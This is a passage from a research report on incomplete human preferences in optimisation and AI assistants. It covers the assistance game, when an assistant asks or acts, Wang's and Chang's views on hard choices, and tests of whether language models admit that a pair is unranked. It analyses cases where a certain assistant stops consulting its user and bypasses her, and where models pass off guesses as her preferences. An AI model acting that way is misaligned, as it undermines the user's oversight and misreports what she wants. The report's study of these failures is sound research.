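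Ou and colleagues list the assumption of complete preferences among the possible causes of failure, along with changing goals, reluctance to give up earlier results and other biases. We cannot tell from their data how much each contributed. Incomplete preferences could explain why someone rates versions with different strengths inconsistently, but not why they rate identical versions differently. The ratings also had no option for "I cannot rank these", so we cannot count how often it would have applied.

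They propose that the program show a timeline of results the person has saved and let her return to any of them, which would help whatever the cause. This would prevent the drift from A+ to A, and she could explore risky designs without fear of losing a good one. They also suggest showing whether the program is exploring or refining, highlighting what has changed since the last round, and occasionally repeating an earlier result to check for consistency. They did not test these remedies.

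The program can treat non-choices as a reason to offer to stop. If she repeatedly calls clearly different new designs equal to the best one, further search will probably bring little improvement. If she has several good designs and cannot rank them, the program can list them and ask whether she wants to pick one or improve one further. If she keeps saying she would rather not spend time on a comparison, the program should offer the best designs so far, even if the model predicts that more rounds would help.

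## What forced answers do to AI assistants and language models

An optimiser shows a person a design and waits for an answer. An AI assistant may act without waiting, for example by refunding a customer, so it also has to decide when to ask its user first. If it learned the user's preferences from forced choices, it may ask too rarely. Language models that answer on someone's behalf create a related problem, because they may rank options that the person has not ranked.

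### Whether to act or ask

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described this decision as a game between a person and a robot, now known as the assistance game. Benavoli and colleagues analyse a version of it in their paper on AI safety. The assistant's only goal is to maximise the person's utility, which it has to learn from her choices. It can switch from the current option to a new one, keep the current one, or ask her. If it asks, she allows or blocks the switch.

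Suppose the assistant has written a new summary for a reader and assigns equal probabilities to it being worth 2 more or 1 less than the current one.

| Assistant's move | Gain if the new summary is better | Gain if it is worse | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Keep the current summary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask someone who never errs | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Ask someone who errs 20% of the time | 1.6 | −0.2 | 0.7 |

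In the basic game, a rational person always picks the option with the higher utility. Asking her is never worse on average than the other moves, because she allows the switch only if it helps. In this example, someone who errs is still worth asking unless she errs more than a third of the time.

An assistant that keeps only a single best estimate never asks a person who makes mistakes, however rare the mistakes are. If it is certain that the new summary is worth 0.5 more, switching gains 0.5. Asking a rational person gains the same, but asking someone who errs 20% of the time gains only 0.4. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulated games in which the assistant learned from 30 noisy comparisons, and the version without a measure of its own uncertainty never asked.

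Asking also takes time. In the table, asking a rational person gains 0.5 more than switching, so the assistant should switch if the interruption lowers her utility by more than that. An assistant that is certain gains nothing by asking, so any penalty for interrupting her will stop it from asking. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that someone who values her supervisory role should not penalise the assistant for contacting her.

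### How a forced choice comes to look like a mistake

The guarantee that the assistant will not bypass a rational person assumes that she has a single utility. Benavoli and colleagues argue that it can fail if her preferences are incomplete and she has to rank every pair anyway:

1. She has two utilities, such as her marks for brevity and faithfulness, and they favour different options.
2. When forced to choose, she combines them with a weight that varies from one occasion to the next.
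3. The assistant assumes that she has a single utility, so it attributes her changing answers to mistakes.
4. An assistant that is certain never asks someone who makes mistakes, so it stops asking her.

She is not irrational in any ordinary sense. If one option is better on both utilities, she picks it every time.

The paper draws the weight from a beta distribution, which covers the values from 0 to 1, with mean t and a strength s that makes the weight steadier as it grows. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the first option's leads on the two utilities. When s is large,

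P(she picks the first) ≈ Φ([t × Δ₁ + (1 − t) × Δ₂] / [τ × |Δ₁ − Δ₂|]), where τ = √(t × (1 − t) / s).

The numerator is the first option's lead at her average weight. The denominator measures how much that lead varies, and it grows as the two utilities diverge. With t = 0.5 and s = 100 for the three summaries, about 95% of her weights fall between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Pair | Lead on brevity | Lead on faithfulness | Average lead | She picks the first | Two answers differ |
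| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A+ and A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Almost always | Almost never |
| A+ and B | 5 | −4 | 0.5 | 87% | 23% |
| A and B | 4 | −4 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

A+ has the same average lead over A as over B, but she wavers only when choosing between A+ and B. A model with one utility and a constant error rate cannot reproduce this difference.

Now suppose she is using B and the assistant could replace it with A+. If the assistant is certain that her weight is 0.5, it expects to gain 0.5 by switching but only 0.43 by asking first, because there is a 13% chance that she would block the switch. It therefore replaces B without asking, even though she cannot rank B and A+.

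Benavoli and colleagues call the current procedure for aligning AI systems "flawed from the start" because it relies on forced choices. Their theorem supports a narrower claim, since the guarantee fails outright only when the assistant is certain. If the assistant instead thinks her average weight is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, it asks her, because asking gains about 0.66 on average while switching gains 0.5.

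The argument also depends on her answers varying. If she always picks the shorter text when she cannot decide, her answers will look consistent. The assistant will then learn a preference for brevity that she does not have, and no one will be able to detect the mistake from her answers.

### What the answer "incomparable" restores

To avoid forcing an answer, Benavoli and colleagues let the user say that two options are incomparable. The assistant then learns several utility functions and rejects a move only if another move is better under its dominance rule.

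| Person | Assistant | One utility | Several utilities, "incomparable" allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational | Certain | Asking ties with the best other move | No move dominates asking |
| Rational | Uncertain | Asking is always optimal | No move dominates asking |
| Makes mistakes | Certain | Asking is never optimal | Another move always dominates asking |
| Makes mistakes | Uncertain | It depends | It depends |

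The paper describes the two sets of results as essentially equivalent, but the second guarantee is weaker for an uncertain assistant. Asking a rational person is optimal when she has one utility, but only undominated when she has several, and switching without asking may be undominated too. If the assistant replaces B with A+, the reader gets marks of 8 and 3. If it asks, in the model she keeps B, with marks of 3 and 7, because A+ is not better on both. Neither result dominates the other, so the assistant has no reason to choose between asking her and bypassing her without a further rule, such as "ask whenever the moves are incomparable".

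Benavoli and colleagues expect an assistant with several utilities to ask more often in practice, because several utilities are harder to estimate than one, which leaves the assistant less certain. That is plausible, but their simulations of the game used a single utility.

### Wang's case against multi-objective agents

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, the philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025) argues that current AI agents cannot identify "incommensurable" options, called incomparable in this report. Agents with several objectives usually combine them into one score or list the undominated options, and Wang argues that neither method can identify incomparable options.

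With a single score, any two options are either ranked or tied. The planning software in a driverless car, for example, adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, then picks the path with the best total. Engineers set the weights by testing, and nobody claims that the weights express a considered ethical judgement.

A list of undominated options leaves the trade-offs open but does not show which of them are hard. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are both on the list because each is better in one respect, but no one would hesitate between them. The list can also include two options between which someone is indifferent. Researchers who simulated hundreds of rules for distributing donated livers in the United States produced such a list and left the choice to policymakers. This reduced the number of rules to consider, but the method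 had no step for identifying which of the remaining choices were hard.

Wang thinks this matters even if everyone agrees about values. Ethics experts could all be certain that several sets of weights are acceptable and that a particular choice is therefore hard, while the agent treats it as easy. The agent also cannot reliably learn people's values from their behaviour. Someone who goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking the choice over.

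Wang argues that keeping a human in the loop does not solve this, because many agents exist to make choices that people have no time for. A car that handed every hard choice to its driver would defeat its purpose and could cause accidents. Wang makes a similar point about automated trading, healthcare and military systems, but sees more room for human input where choices are rare or slow.

### Whether an explicit answer meets the objection

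The four-answer model of Drago and colleagues, which includes "incomparable" as an answer, can distinguish cases that a list of undominated options treats alike. The following probabilities are for two objectives, with the conflict sensitivity γ at 0.5 and the other parameters as in the earlier example. If one option leads by 20 on one objective and trails by 1 on the other, as in the choice about the cake, "better" has a probability of 89%. If it leads by 10 on one and trails by 10 on the other, "incomparable" has a probability of over 99%. If the options match on both objectives, "equal" is the most likely answer.

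The result depends on γ. With γ at 1, the model gives "incomparable" a probability of over 99% in the first case too, which is the error Wang describes. Drago and colleagues derived an upper limit of 0.71 on γ for two objectives, which excludes this value. Wang's argument therefore applies to agents that return only a best option or an undominated list, but not to every program with several objectives.

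Wang accepts that a program could in principle learn to predict when people find options incommensurable, but considers this very different from deliberating about those options. Prediction is enough for an optimiser, because its task is to find out how one person compares the options.

Wang's practical objection is harder to dismiss: an "incommensurable" button works only if people can tell incommensurability from indifference and uncertainty, and Wang doubts that the general public can do this reliably. A small group of experts might, but they would not represent everyone else. Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment partly answers this objection, since almost everyone called two identical gambles a tie. But participants also said "don't know" when they lacked information, so that answer alone cannot distinguish incomplete preferences from ignorance. The objection about representation does not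 apply to an optimiser that serves one person.

Wang suggests using an ensemble, a group of scoring models with slightly different weights. The agent has a preference only if all the models agree, and treats the choice as hard if they conflict. This is the earlier rule for several utility functions, with a scoring model in place of each function. Wang presents the ensemble as a concept and does not test it. Wang also does not specify who chooses the range of weights, though a person's own answers could help settle that question.

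### Chang's proposal to bring people in at hard choices

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines should recognise hard choices so that people can make them. Chang calls a choice hard when the options are on a par, the fourth relation described earlier. The machine should then "halt its processing and await human input", as Wang quotes the rule.

This definition is narrower than "I cannot rank these". Chang holds that a machine may toss a coin if it is uncertain which option is better, if the options are incomparable, or if the question is vague. If the options are on a par, nothing about the options themselves ever makes a coin toss acceptable. In an interview with the student newspaper Cherwell, *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang also distinguishes hard choices from missing information and incomparability. A program that followed Chang strictly would have to identify which kind of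 unranked pair it had, and the person may not be able to say.

Chang wants people involved in hard choices not only for accuracy but also because committing to an option can make it the best one for them. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, which summarises a talk Chang gave in February 2025, says that people facing a hard choice either commit or drift. If a woman is choosing between Tom, Dick and Harry, who are on a par, committing to Harry makes him the best person for her to spend her life with. If she drifts into a relationship with him, he remains on a par with the other two. A machine might predict which commitment she would make, but Chang argues that acting on the prediction would misalign the machine with the woman's values unless she actually made that commitment.

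Someone can reject this account of value and still use the distinction. Suppose the reader picks B over A+. If she has decided that faithfulness should count for more from now on, the program should lower its estimate of her weight on brevity below 0.44. If she picked B only because she needed a summary, it should leave the estimate unchanged. The program could ask her whether her choice applies just this time or from now on.

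Wang objects that people have long let ordinary software make decisions for them without requiring it to recognise hard choices. Wang also sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona. That seems right for most summaries, where either option would do. But Wang's worry about speed hardly applies to a design search, because the person is already there and nothing goes wrong while the program waits, so Chang's proposal suits human-in-the-loop optimisation better than driving.

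### Whether language models admit that a pair is unranked

An assistant built on a language model may have to infer from a user's stated preferences whether she has ranked two particular options. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on this task.

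In one task, researchers gave each model a list of pairwise preferences among 100 items and asked whether one item was preferred to another. Two items can be ranked by transitivity if a chain of stated preferences links them. If no chain links them in either direction, the list leaves them unranked. The researchers used lists of 50, 80 and 150 comparisons and asked each type of question 30 times. Some prompts let the model answer freely, while others offered multiple-choice answers that included "there is not enough information to decide".

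The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the longest lists. The ranked pairs in it were difficult, connected by chains of length nine.

| Model | Unranked, free answer | Unranked, multiple choice | Ranked, free answer | Ranked, multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
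| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

Claude's free answers rarely identified a pair as unranked, doing so only 13% of the time even with the shortest lists. Claude usually chose between the two items by comparing how many others each one beat or lost to. Gemini sometimes answered as if the user had made a typing error, and 40% of its wrong answers stated that no chain existed but chose an item anyway.

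GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b scored high on unranked pairs, but both often stopped searching too early and called ranked pairs unranked as well. Their high scores therefore do not show that they recognised unranked pairs, since a program that always answered "not enough information" would score 100% on them. With chains of length three, all four models found the ranking every time.

On a test with equal numbers of these ranked and unranked pairs, the multiple-choice format would raise Gemini's accuracy from 75% to 100% and Claude's from 50% to 67%, but the other two models would do slightly worse. An assistant's designer therefore has to test both kinds of pair, because the new option would look like a complete success if tested only on unranked pairs.

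In another task, the models saw one person's full ranking of 50 items and had to say which of two bundles she preferred. The ranking did not settle the question when neither bundle was at least as good as the other item by item. All four models nearly always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle had about 20. They rarely said that this was an assumption. When allowed to write code, the models built the same rule into their programs.

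These tasks measure whether a model can tell what follows from stated preferences. The correct answer is "not enough information" whether the person has no ranking or has one they have not mentioned, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can recognise an incomplete preference. Hosseini and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Dickerson and others, *Who gets the kidney?*, in which models did not reproduce the indecision that people express about hard moral choices.

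All four models date from 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones, so the percentages may not hold for current models. The test is easy to repeat on whichever model an assistant uses.

### When a language model replaces the human judge

Researchers already use language models as stand-ins for people when collecting preferences. If the model must choose between A+ and B for the reader, it may apply a fixed rule, such as always choosing the shorter text. The reader's own forced choices would differ between two occasions 23% of the time, which at least hints at a problem, but the model's choices might never differ.

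An optimiser would treat this consistency as strong evidence. Suppose it starts by assigning equal probability to A+ being 1 higher in utility than B and 1 lower. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, ten independent choices of A+ raise the probability that A+ is higher to more than 99.99%. But ten applications of one rule are not independent evidence about the reader, and they do not show whether she accepts the rule.

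Changing the randomness of a model's output is unlikely to expose this. Hosseini and colleagues gave 60 unsettled bundle comparisons to Claude and gpt-oss-120b at two randomness settings, one of them minimal, and neither model ever declined to choose. Worked examples and instructions not to make assumptions did not reliably solve the problem either.

A language model can turn the user's stated preferences into comparisons, and a simple search program can follow every chain of comparisons to find exactly which pairs are ranked. The model can then explain the result without having to deduce the ranking itself. If the search finds no chain between two options, the assistant should ask her or say that it is guessing. Otherwise, as Hosseini and colleagues warn, it may take actions she has not authorised and present them as her preferences.

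### When the assistant has to act anyway

Sometimes the assistant cannot ask the reader. Suppose it must publish a summary by noon and the reader is on a plane. A list containing both A+ and B doesn't settle which one to publish, but a completed ranking does. If the assistant sets the weight on brevity to 0.5, it picks A+, which is undominated. A complete ranking also prevents it from switching from A+ to B and then to A.

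A completed ranking may serve her better than a question, even when she is available to answer. For weights between 0.4 and 0.6, A+ scores at most 0.4 less than B. If an interruption would lower her score by more than 0.4 on the same scale, publishing A+ without asking is better under every weight she accepts. An assistant that makes dozens of small choices a day could take up far more of her time with questions than its better choices would save.

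Wang sees two alternatives to asking. The agent can pick arbitrarily, which is fast and takes little computation, or it can revise its own objectives until it prefers one option. No current agent can revise its objectives as freely as people do, and one that could might drift away from what people want. One possible advantage Wang considers is that we might be able to hold such an agent accountable for its choice, whereas a random pick partly releases it from responsibility.

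But Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should sometimes welcome the responsibility gaps that autonomous machines create. Some people may prefer not to make a painful choice themselves. Perhaps this was true of some of those who asked for a coin flip in the kidney experiment.

This is a good reason to complete a ranking in order to act, but not to learn from the result. As with any other rule for picking between undominated designs, the assistant should not record its choice as the reader's preference. It should let her see and change the rule, and it should ask more readily before an action that is hard to undo, such as issuing a refund, than before writing a summary she can replace later.
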